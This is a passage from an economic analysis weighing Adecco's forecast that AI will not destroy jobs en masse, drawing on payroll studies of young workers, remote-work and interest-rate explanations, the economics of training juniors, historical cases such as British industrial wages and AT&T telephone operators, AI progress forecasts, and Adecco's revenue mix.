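Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the more and less exposed occupations had each started with 100 young workers, the more exposed ones would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the others. This 19% is the latest headline estimate. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

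Earlier versions of the paper had headline estimates of 13% and then 16%, but these came from a different calculation and aren't part of the same series as the current figures. That calculation compared exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a retailer cut its young programmers and young shelf-stackers by the same proportion, the method attributed the cut to the retailer's own troubles. Only a larger fall among the programmers counted towards the estimate. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the within-firm comparison became less stable. It still points to a decline, but its precision depends on which firms they include. They now lead with the simple gap, which was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

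The gap widened, but by less than a comparison of 13% with 19% would suggest. The study also lost some of its best defense against the objection that young people in exposed jobs may happen to work for struggling firms.

Firms hired fewer young people rather than pushing them out. The rate at which young workers left AI-exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs, while the hiring rate fell further. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. Young employment fell most in jobs where people mostly ask Claude to do the task for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly ask it for help.

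The 19% figure probably does not apply to the whole country, because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew only about 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a gap not statistically different from zero. In the ADP data, the gap was 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps, both over 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than less exposed ones.

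The shortfall is also small next to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them held exposed jobs in 2022. Even if none of the missing young workers had found a job elsewhere, the shortfall would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

An exposure rating does not prove that an employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger of Harvard University looked for signs of actual use by searching almost 200 million job advertisements for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's work. They classed any firm that had advertised such a job as an adopter. They then used LinkedIn profiles to count junior and senior staff at about 281,000 US firms up to March 2025. The 10,433 adopters were only 3.7% of the firms but had 16%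 of the employees.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter and again found a relative fall of about 9%, so the cause can't be something that affected everyone at a firm equally. The fall was steepest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

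Here too, the cause was slower hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have. The paper calls this a reduction of about 80%, but that figure is relative to an average of five junior hires across all firms, most of which are small. Adopters make about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so a reduction of about 25% is more realistic.

Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to work on AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over soon, since it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They add that the decline may prove temporary if managers expected too much of AI. But the early decline could also mean that something other than AI reduced junior hiring at these firms.

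### Rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often postpone hiring when borrowing is expensive. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at about 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at the AI-adopting firms in their study had not reacted more strongly to earlier surprises in monetary policy than junior employment elsewhere.

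Government records are consistent with this. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker of the Census Bureau found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries and states fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, so interest rates probably contributed, but most of the decline needs another explanation.

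Technology companies overhired during the pandemic and later cut back, which could also have hurt beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations and then technology firms from their data, and the results barely changed. They also followed a smaller set of firms back to 2018. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17 or so.

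Some of the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) documents worsening conditions in those jobs before the chatbot's release. In his Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming dates the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022. AI may still have contributed to the later decline, because a decline can begin for one reason and continue for another. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the exposed jobs in the payroll data were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position, and the fall continued for more than three years after that.

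Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for weak entry-level hiring. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues, so remote firms have a reason to prefer experienced workers. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In this study, as in others, the two effects are hard to separate because jobs that can be done remotely also tend to be exposed to AI. Software developers, for example, can work from home and are exposed to AI, while neither is true of electricians.

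On its own, AI exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing an occupation well above average exposure with one well below. Remote work alone predicted a fall of about the same size. When the analysis included both, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Firms that offered remote or hybrid posts in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that did not.

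Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in their August revision. Accounting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points, and when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ because of the data. They use payrolls and identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and identify juniors by job level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at jobs that people can't do from home. Among these too, young employment grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work can't easily explain that.

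The Harvard study identifies adopters directly, but it doesn't settle how much of the fall in junior employment at those firms was caused by AI. Earlier research suggests that firms that took up remote work were later quicker to adopt AI, so remote work may explain some of the fall. Deming argues that the two causes build on each other, because remote work broke junior jobs into digital pieces that a machine could read. If so, there may be no clean way to separate their effects.

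Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation more than adjusting for any other factor Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which could explain some of the gap. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

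The low-hire, low-fire economy would make it hard for young people to find work even without AI. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, identifies the depressed hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-induced losses in high-tech industries. The finding about high-tech industries is weak evidence against the payroll study, because the losses in that study fell on one age group and extended well beyond technology. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compared several causes, including weak overall demand for labour and the contraction of manufacturing. It attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to the news site Higher Ed Dive. However, wanting applicants to have AI skills is different from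 replacing them with AI.

AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much. Machuel's concession was fair and more cautious than much of the commentary on young workers.

### How slower hiring does harm

A firm with 100 junior staff might lose 30% of them every year to promotion, other employers and changes of career. It needs to hire 30 juniors a year to stay at 100. If it hires only 15 a year, it will have 85 juniors after one year, about 75 after two and about 67 after three, without dismissing anyone.

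The 45 people it didn't hire are still worse off. Some will find other work. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. But a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a warehouse earns less and learns little that an employer of analysts would pay for. Lambert and Schindler cite earlier research in which people who started work in a bad year remained worse off long afterwards. They also expect a lasting fall in junior hiring to reduce productivity, because fewer people would gain experience.

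### The training problem

Self-interest may not lead firms to prevent this. They will need experienced staff later, but a firm that trains someone can't be sure of keeping her.

Imagine that a junior costs a firm 60,000 more over three years than having AI do the same work. After that she is experienced, and worth 100,000 to the firm beyond her pay if she stays. If she leaves, the firm gets nothing. With a chance *p* that she stays, the firm's expected gain is

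*p* × 100,000 − 60,000

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 60%. A firm that keeps three quarters of its juniors gains 15,000 on each, while one that keeps half loses 10,000.

If ten such firms each train ten juniors and keep five, each spends 600,000 and gets back 500,000. The juniors who leave take their skills to one of the other nine firms, where those skills are worth just as much, though the juniors may receive part of the benefit as higher pay. Together the ten firms spend 6 million to produce experienced workers worth 10 million. Yet any one firm would be 100,000 better off if it stopped training and hired from the rest. If all ten stopped training, there would be nobody left to hire, and they would save 6 million but lose 10 million.

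Juniors could in principle solve the problem by accepting very low pay while they learn, but few can afford to, and minimum wages limit how low pay can go. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais in which hiring inexperienced workers revealed how able they were. The benefit went to the workers, who could show their record to any employer, rather than to the firm that had taken the risk. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for the economy, as they did before AI. AI changes the 60,000 figure. If better software raised it to 80,000, a firm would need to keep more than 80% of its juniors.

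The 100,000 could also change. If AI could do much of the experienced worker's job and her value fell to 50,000, training would not pay for itself even if every junior stayed. It would then be sensible for firms, at least in their own interests, to stop hiring juniors. Machuel's warning about talent pipelines depends on experienced people remaining valuable. That assumption fits the rest of Adecco's forecast, but it becomes less certain the faster AI improves.

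*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a whole labour market over time. When AI makes staff much more productive, firms in the model freeze junior hiring because their existing staff can do all the work. Later, too few juniors have become senior, so firms rush to hire beginners, which eventually produces too many seniors and another freeze. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors returns to what it was. People who looked for a first job during the freeze are a "lost cohort", while those who come just after them benefit from the shortage.

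The ratio of juniors to seniors changes permanently only if AI helps juniors learn faster. Suppose firms employ 100 seniors and ten leave each year. If no juniors leave and one in five becomes a senior each year, firms need 50 juniors to replace the ten. If AI raises this to two in five, they need only 25. There would then be fewer entry-level jobs, but the supply of experienced workers wouldn't shrink, contrary to Machuel's warning. It isn't clear that AI does speed up learning. Friebel and colleagues cite studies in which novices with AI quickly caught up with better colleagues, but also one in which students with unrestricted access to AI did worse in exams taken without it.

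### Redesigned jobs, retraining and cooperation

Machuel told Reuters that companies needed to reinvent junior jobs so that AI complements the people in them. A firm could do this by giving juniors harder work once AI has taken over the simple tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this change in job advertisements up to early April 2025. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in advertisements for juniors, but senior tasks did not replace them. These employers were removing work from junior jobs without reinventing them as Machuel proposes, though many may have begun to do so since.

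The economist Antonin Bergeaud, in *Why AI will reshuffle your work, not steal your career*, proposes that firms reserve some tasks for training even if a machine could do them faster. Juniors would probably learn more, but at the firm's expense. If the reserved tasks added 10,000 to the cost of each junior in the example above, the firm would have to keep more than 70% of them instead of 60%. Giving juniors harder work lowers the share it must keep if they can do the work well with AI's help, because they earn back more of their cost while they learn. Employers have much more reason to make this second change on their own.

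If remote work is the main problem, the remedy has little to do with AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* recommends that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. Lambert and Schindler cite an experimental study that offers some support for this. At a fully remote firm, new employees who started with a period in person were later more productive and less likely to leave. When employees stay longer, a firm is more likely to recover what it spent on training them.

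Retraining seems less suited to beginners. In November Machuel reported growing demand for courses that prepare companies' employees to use AI, according to Corriere del Ticino, but those courses don't reach people who haven't been hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had grown more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers had done better in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. They call this pattern only suggestive. If it holds, a graduate who can't find a first job mostly lacks practice, and another course would give her more of the knowledge that AI can already supply.

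Cooperation with governments and schools could address the training problem more directly, because the public gains from trained workers whichever firm employs them. A grant of 15,000 per junior would lower the firm's cost to 45,000, so training would pay if more than 45% of juniors stayed. Some grants would go to firms that would have trained the juniors anyway. If half did, each additional trainee would cost the public 30,000, which is still less than the 40,000 by which the value of the training exceeds its cost. Revill doesn't report what kind of cooperation Machuel wants, and its effect would depend heavily on whether it includes money or work placements, or only advice about what to teach.

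### Whether companies are correcting course

Machuel said in November that several companies that had sharply cut their hiring of beginners were now correcting their plans. There are good reasons to expect some companies to do this. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that managers stopped hiring beginners in early 2023 because they expected too much of AI. If they are right, managers who were disappointed should start hiring beginners again. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, a shortage of senior workers eventually forces companies to do so.

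There is some independent evidence that some employers have changed their minds about AI. Stenlund (2026), in *Storbolag sparkade tusentals på grund av AI*, reported in July that several of the largest US companies were hiring again after more than a year of restraint. In an Associated Press article on the rehiring of laid-off staff, Bussewitz (2026) described an "AI boomerang", in which companies refill posts they had eliminated. She wrote that it is hard to know how common this is. One of her examples is Ford, which hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control fell short.

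Those engineers are experienced. A company that finds it relied too much on AI needs people who can do the job immediately, and can correct its mistake without hiring any beginners. It may even make the training problem worse by hiring experienced people other firms trained.

There is less evidence about beginners. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) covers a report in which most firms planned to keep hiring for entry-level jobs. This counts against a general end to junior hiring, but it doesn't rule out a decline, since a firm that cut its graduate intake from thirty to ten would still be hiring. In October, International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026) described a widening gap between experienced employees and people at the start of their careers. In December, EconoTimes' *Companies Investing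 in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reported that US employers had advertised more openings for experienced workers over the past year and offered fewer opportunities to newcomers.

A recovery in the hiring rate can also overstate the recovery in hiring. Tucker found that the rate for young workers in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because those industries employed fewer young workers. An industry with 100 young workers that hires 25 a year has a hiring rate of 25%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 22, the rate is again 25%, but three fewer young people are hired each year.

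Machuel may have seen a change that the statistics don't yet cover. His clients are in some 60 countries, while most of this evidence is American. The payroll data in the August revision end in June, five months before he spoke, and show the gap for young workers still widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month, so if enough US companies have corrected course, the gap should stop widening in the figures for late 2026 and early 2027.

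## The argument from steam, electricity and computers

Adecco's forecast could still be right even if the gap for young workers keeps widening, because it allows for some workers losing out during the transition. For later years, the forecast relies on what happened with steam, electricity, information technology and the internet, the examples Machuel gave Revill. Each eliminated some occupations, but none left a large part of the population permanently without work, and Adecco expects the same of AI.

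Four cases give only limited support for a forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about how often something happens. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For four technologies that gives 5/6, or 83%, which is about as much confidence as Adecco's word "likely" suggests and leaves a one in six chance that AI will be different. The number is only a rough guide, because information technology and the internet are hardly two separate cases, and economists could lengthen the list with railways and tractors. Counting also can't establish whether AI belongs on the list, which depends on why employment recovered after the earlier technologies.

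### Displacement and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains the recoveries in terms of tasks. When machines take over tasks, firms need fewer people for the same output. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more or spend their savings elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, a shop that moves its sales online needs fewer cashiers, but it needs people to photograph the goods, pack them and deal with returns.

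Acemoglu and Restrepo use "reinstatement" to mean the effect of new tasks, which always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. But higher productivity can leave workers with a smaller share even when it creates jobs.

Reinstatement can lag behind displacement. US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper than it had earlier. They attribute this to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The personal computer and the internet, two of Machuel's four examples, spread during those decades. Employment still grew, so he is right that neither destroyed jobs on a mass scale, but they support him less well than the two older technologies on his list.

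### When automation adds jobs to an industry

Another economist, James Bessen, used demand to explain why automation adds jobs in some industries and removes them in others. In American cotton, steel and car making, employment grew for decades while machines reduced the labour needed for each yard, ton or car, because lower prices attracted so many new customers. Once most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further price cuts sold little more of it, and employment fell.

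A simplified formula captures the idea. Let *s* be the share of labour that AI saves on each unit of output, and let *e* be the strength of customers' response to price, so that a 1% price cut raises sales by about *e* per cent. Assume that AI costs nothing and that prices fall in line with labour costs. Labour per unit and the price then both fall to (1 − *s*) of their old level, and sales change by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Employment is sales multiplied by labour per unit, so it changes by a factor of

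(1 − *s*)^(−*e*) × (1 − *s*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

If AI saves 40% of the labour, the results are:

| Response to price (*e*) | Change in sales | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −40% |
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | none |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% |

Few people would buy a house because surveys had become cheaper, so *e* is probably low for surveyors who inspect houses for buyers. If it is 0.5, about 77 out of 100 surveyors keep their jobs. *e* may be higher for custom software, because many small businesses would like a program of their own and can't afford one. If it is 1.5, the number of programmers rises from 100 to 129, but only because customers buy more than twice as much software.

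The assumption about prices favors job growth. Suppose software firms lower their prices by only 20%, because the AI costs money or because they keep part of the saving as profit. With the same technology and *e* still at 1.5, sales rise by 40% and the number of programmers falls from 100 to 84, a loss of 16% instead of a gain of 29%.

The formula also covers only one industry at a time. The 23 surveyors may find work wherever house buyers spend the money they save, so total employment can hold up even if most of the affected industries shrink. Historical evidence is needed to judge how long this takes and how it affects pay.

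### British wages during industrialisation

Adecco expects AI to raise real wages "ultimately". During Britain's industrialisation, workers had to wait decades for substantial real wage growth. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, around the end of the pause.

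The pause was worst in its middle years, from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average pay began to rise.

Allen attributes the delay to the need for capital. The new technology raised demand for machines and buildings, which increased the return to their owners. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. The owners invested much of their profit. By about 1850, investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with productivity. By 1900, labour's share had returned to its late-eighteenth-century level.

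Newer data challenge part of this story. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, put the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at about 39%. He also pointed out that the rise in real wages would be 18% using Allen's own cost-of-living index. More importantly, he found no fall in labour's share of income, which went from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

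Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought, such as bread. That is the right method for measuring living standards, but to calculate labour's share, wages should be adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, as Crafts did. Those products included cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper.

Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The steam age arrived only after 1830, some six decades after James Watt patented his engine. The population was also growing fast. Crafts estimates that such growth would have lowered real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so even a small rise was a good result by comparison.

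In his account, machines did less harm to workers than in Allen's, but this makes steam a less useful precedent for AI. If steam raised productivity slowly, Britain's experience can't show what happens when a technology saves labour quickly. Both accounts are also bleak for people living at the time, because real pay grew by only 0.2% or 0.3% a year for sixty years. The most optimistic estimate that Crafts mentions, which he doesn't accept, is about 0.6%. Adecco's prediction about wages could come true just as slowly, in which case most people now at work would retire before seeing much change.

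### American telephone operators

Wages are a poor measure of whether displaced workers found new jobs. A better test is the automation of telephone exchanges in the United States, where telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for women in 1920. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next twenty years AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators in over half of the network with mechanical switches, one city at a time. The switches let callers dial numbers themselves.

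Cities switched at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare those that had switched with similar ones that had not. It uses census records for 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of the age group's employment, but turnover was high, so the switch may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

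Even so, the employment rate of young women who came of age after the switch did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants and cafés. The limited wage data show no significant drop in pay. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks very much like reinstatement. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women because so many were available.

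The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them by matching census records with family trees, since many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were less likely to have a job than similar operators elsewhere. Those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the older ones, had stopped working.

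A national employment rate would have shown almost none of this. The case therefore supports Machuel's claim about mass job destruction, but that claim would have been little comfort to a 35-year-old operator. The job losses from AI have so far fallen on beginners instead, though many of them seem to have found other work, as the young women did in the 1920s and 1930s.

Two features of the case limit how far it supports Adecco's claim. First, the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, which had fewer suitable jobs for young women, and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand for workers. Losing an occupation is also harder in a low-hire economy like that of the United States in late 2026, though it is far from a depression. Second, the shock affected only 2% of young women's jobs, which offices and restaurants could replace much more easily than 20%. Feigenbaum and Gross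 acknowledge that AI could affect a larger share of employment, but they doubt that many single uses of it will affect so large a group so abruptly.

### If AI can also do the new tasks

Mechanical switches could connect telephone calls but not type letters, so women who would otherwise have become operators could still work as typists. AI may not leave such alternatives, because a system that can do most office work might take over both the old job and the job expected to replace it.

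Adecco Group expects AI to create work in "orchestration, oversight and integration". For example, a claims handler might stop writing letters to customers and start checking letters that an AI agent writes. But AI could also learn to check letters. If the next model makes fewer mistakes than the handler does, the new job may last only a few years.

The demand formula has the same weakness. If AI saves 40% of the labour in an industry, higher sales can plausibly make up for the lost jobs. If it saves 99% and *e* is 1.5, the formula gives ten times as many jobs, but only if customers buy a thousand times as much. That would be absurd for nearly any product. If AI saves all the labour, extra sales create no jobs.

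People could still find work beside an AI that was better than them at everything, as long as there was too little of it to do all the work. A hospital with limited computing power might use it all for diagnosis and employ people to schedule appointments. But if computing became so cheap that AI could schedule appointments for $3 an hour, the hospital would have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Adecco might then be right about employment but wrong that real wages will rise, unless prices fell faster than pay.

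Manual and personal work might remain because, as Adecco notes, the complexity of the real world limits AI's impact on many jobs in care, services and skilled trades. Displaced office workers could move into some of these jobs, but a 50-year-old accountant can't quickly retrain as an electrician, and a rush of applicants would tend to lower pay. The same press release describes robots as increasingly important in factories, logistics and healthcare, so there may be fewer of these jobs in future.

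Speed matters because people adjust slowly. If working lives last about forty years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. An occupation can therefore shrink by 30% over thirty years without dismissing anyone if employers replace only some of the people who retire. If it shrinks by 30% in three years, retirements cover only about a quarter of the loss, and the other workers who lose their jobs have to look for new work at the same time.

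Some forecasters expect AI to move at the faster of these speeds. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and describes such systems as able to automate all white-collar work. If this forecast is right, much of what Adecco calls its least likely scenario could become technically possible in a little over a year.

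Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research brings better AI sooner, which can speed up research again. Lifland and colleagues then extended several recent trends and used a more detailed model. Depending on the method, they estimated that an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028.

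There are reasons to be careful with the forecast. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. The biggest reason they changed their minds was METR's new estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development.

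In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their earlier scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to around 75%. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records had all expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

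The AI Futures Project's dates may therefore be too early again. This matters less for Adecco's claim because Adecco's scenarios cover the next decade. If AI that can do all white-collar work arrived in 2031 instead of 2027, it would still have five years to affect employment in that period.

### How fast organisations can change

Being able to automate a job is different from automating it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't regard such bottlenecks as fixed, and want to find ways to make drug testing faster.

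Narayanan and Kapoor had already grouped AI with earlier technologies, as Machuel does. Their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, despite how much they transformed society.

Kapoor and colleagues also dispute the view of AI's abilities in most forecasts of explosive progress. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is a fair challenge to a forecast that depends on AI doing AI research, but it applies only to the models they tested and may not hold for long. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

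AT&T is an example of an organisational bottleneck. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but the company didn't begin to automate until the late 1910s, and the process took nearly a century. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) say much of the delay arose because nearly everything else AT&T did depended on its operators, so the company couldn't replace them without changing the rest of its business.

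The change was slow across the country, but within a city AT&T usually moved all its subscribers to dial telephones at once. An operator might therefore work for years with no visible threat to her job and then lose it suddenly. Slow adoption across a country protects total employment much better than it protects individual workers.

AI may also be easier to adopt than mechanical switching was. AT&T had to install new machinery in each exchange and put a dial on every telephone, while a firm can often use a new AI model on its existing computers. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Organisational bottlenecks will probably delay AI adoption for longer in a hospital than in an advertising agency.

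The reply by Kapoor and colleagues therefore supports Adecco's claim more strongly for the next few years than for the long run. If companies need twenty years to reorganise around AI that can do nearly all office work, a sudden collapse is unlikely, and retirements can absorb much of the change. But slow change alone doesn't create new tasks for people. After those twenty years, there could still be much less office work for people, and whether they had found other work would depend on what AI still couldn't do.

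### What "no evidence" can establish

An economist studying American telephone operators in 1910 could have said much what Machuel says about AI, that there was no sign of mass job losses in the data so far. Mechanical switching had existed for over twenty years, and telephone companies were hiring more operators as their networks grew. She would have been right that the machines had not yet done much harm, but wrong to tell a young operator that her occupation was safe. She would also have been right to predict that young women in general would still find work.

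Today's data can be used to predict the effects of later AI more reliably if job losses grow gradually than if they jump once AI passes some threshold. Suppose AI that saves 10% of the work in an occupation reduces employment there by 1%. If the losses grow in proportion, AI that saves 20% of the work will reduce employment by about 2%, so small losses now are good evidence that moderately better AI won't cause a collapse.

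Lorry driving could work differently. Software that drives on motorways but not in towns still needs someone in the cab. As it improves from handling half of the miles to 95% of them, every lorry keeps its driver, so the improvement doesn't appear in employment figures. Once it can handle the rest, the haulage company may not need a driver at all. Stable employment during the years when the software needed a driver would be almost no evidence about what happens once it doesn't.

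Many office jobs probably fall between these two cases. A lawyer who has to check every contract an AI drafts is like the driver, but her firm can use the time she saves to manage with fewer lawyers while she still checks every contract. Stable employment would be stronger evidence for Adecco's claim if it lasted for several years after many firms had let AI do whole jobs without a person checking each step.

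Economists could test the historical argument more directly by following the new jobs as well as the old ones. The typists and secretaries of the 1920s did work that a telephone switch could never do. If the people firms now hire to supervise AI agents still have that work after several more generations of models, AI will look more like the technologies on Machuel's list. If those jobs disappear almost as fast as firms create them, the comparison with steam and electricity will have failed, even if total employment has not yet fallen.

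## Adecco's business interests and its own hiring data

The Next Web noted in July that Adecco "sells human labour for a living", which gives it a reason to predict that employers will keep needing people. But Adecco also earns money from layoffs, retraining and selling automation, so its interests don't all favour the same forecast.

### How Adecco earns money

Adecco Group divides its revenue into five services. Gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs such as temporary workers' wages, is the better guide to which of them matter most:

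| Service | Revenue in 2025 | Share of gross profit | Adecco earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary staffing | €17.2 billion | 54% | employers need extra workers |
| Outsourcing and consulting | €4.6 billion | 22% | clients hand over tasks or engineering projects |
| Permanent placement | €0.6 billion | 12% | employers hire staff of their own |
| Outplacement | €0.5 billion | 8% | employers lay people off |
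| Training | €0.3 billion | 4% | people need new skills |

Adecco keeps about 14 cents of each euro clients pay for temporary staff, because most of the rest goes to the workers. It keeps roughly 70 cents of each euro from outplacement, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Layoffs therefore bring Adecco high-margin business. In 2025, its outplacement revenue grew by 5% while its permanent placement revenue shrank by 6%.

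An employment collapse would still hurt the company. Temporary and permanent placement together bring in 66% of gross profit. If a slump cut the profit from placement by a fifth, Adecco would lose about 13% of its total gross profit, and outplacement would have to grow by about 165% to make up for it. Adecco Group's *Q3 2023 Results* (2023) reports that outplacement revenue grew by 84% in a year. The same growth again would recover only half of the loss.

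Training and "hybrid workforce orchestration" sell best to managers who think that AI will change nearly every job and that people will still do those jobs, which is what Adecco told the public in July. Managers have no reason to pay for either service if they expect AI to change nothing, and they won't pay to retrain their staff if they expect it to replace them all. In the press release for the whitepaper, Machuel called orchestration "exactly our mission".

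These businesses are still small. Training revenue fell by 10% in 2025, and Adecco's revenue from orchestration isn't visible because orchestration isn't one of the five services. In 2025, Adecco and the US software company Salesforce started a joint venture, r.Potential, to help large companies reorganise their workforces around AI. Demand for AI training seems to be growing. Adecco Group's *Q2 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the training company General Assembly increased its sales to businesses by 19%, which Adecco credits to General Assembly's AI courses.

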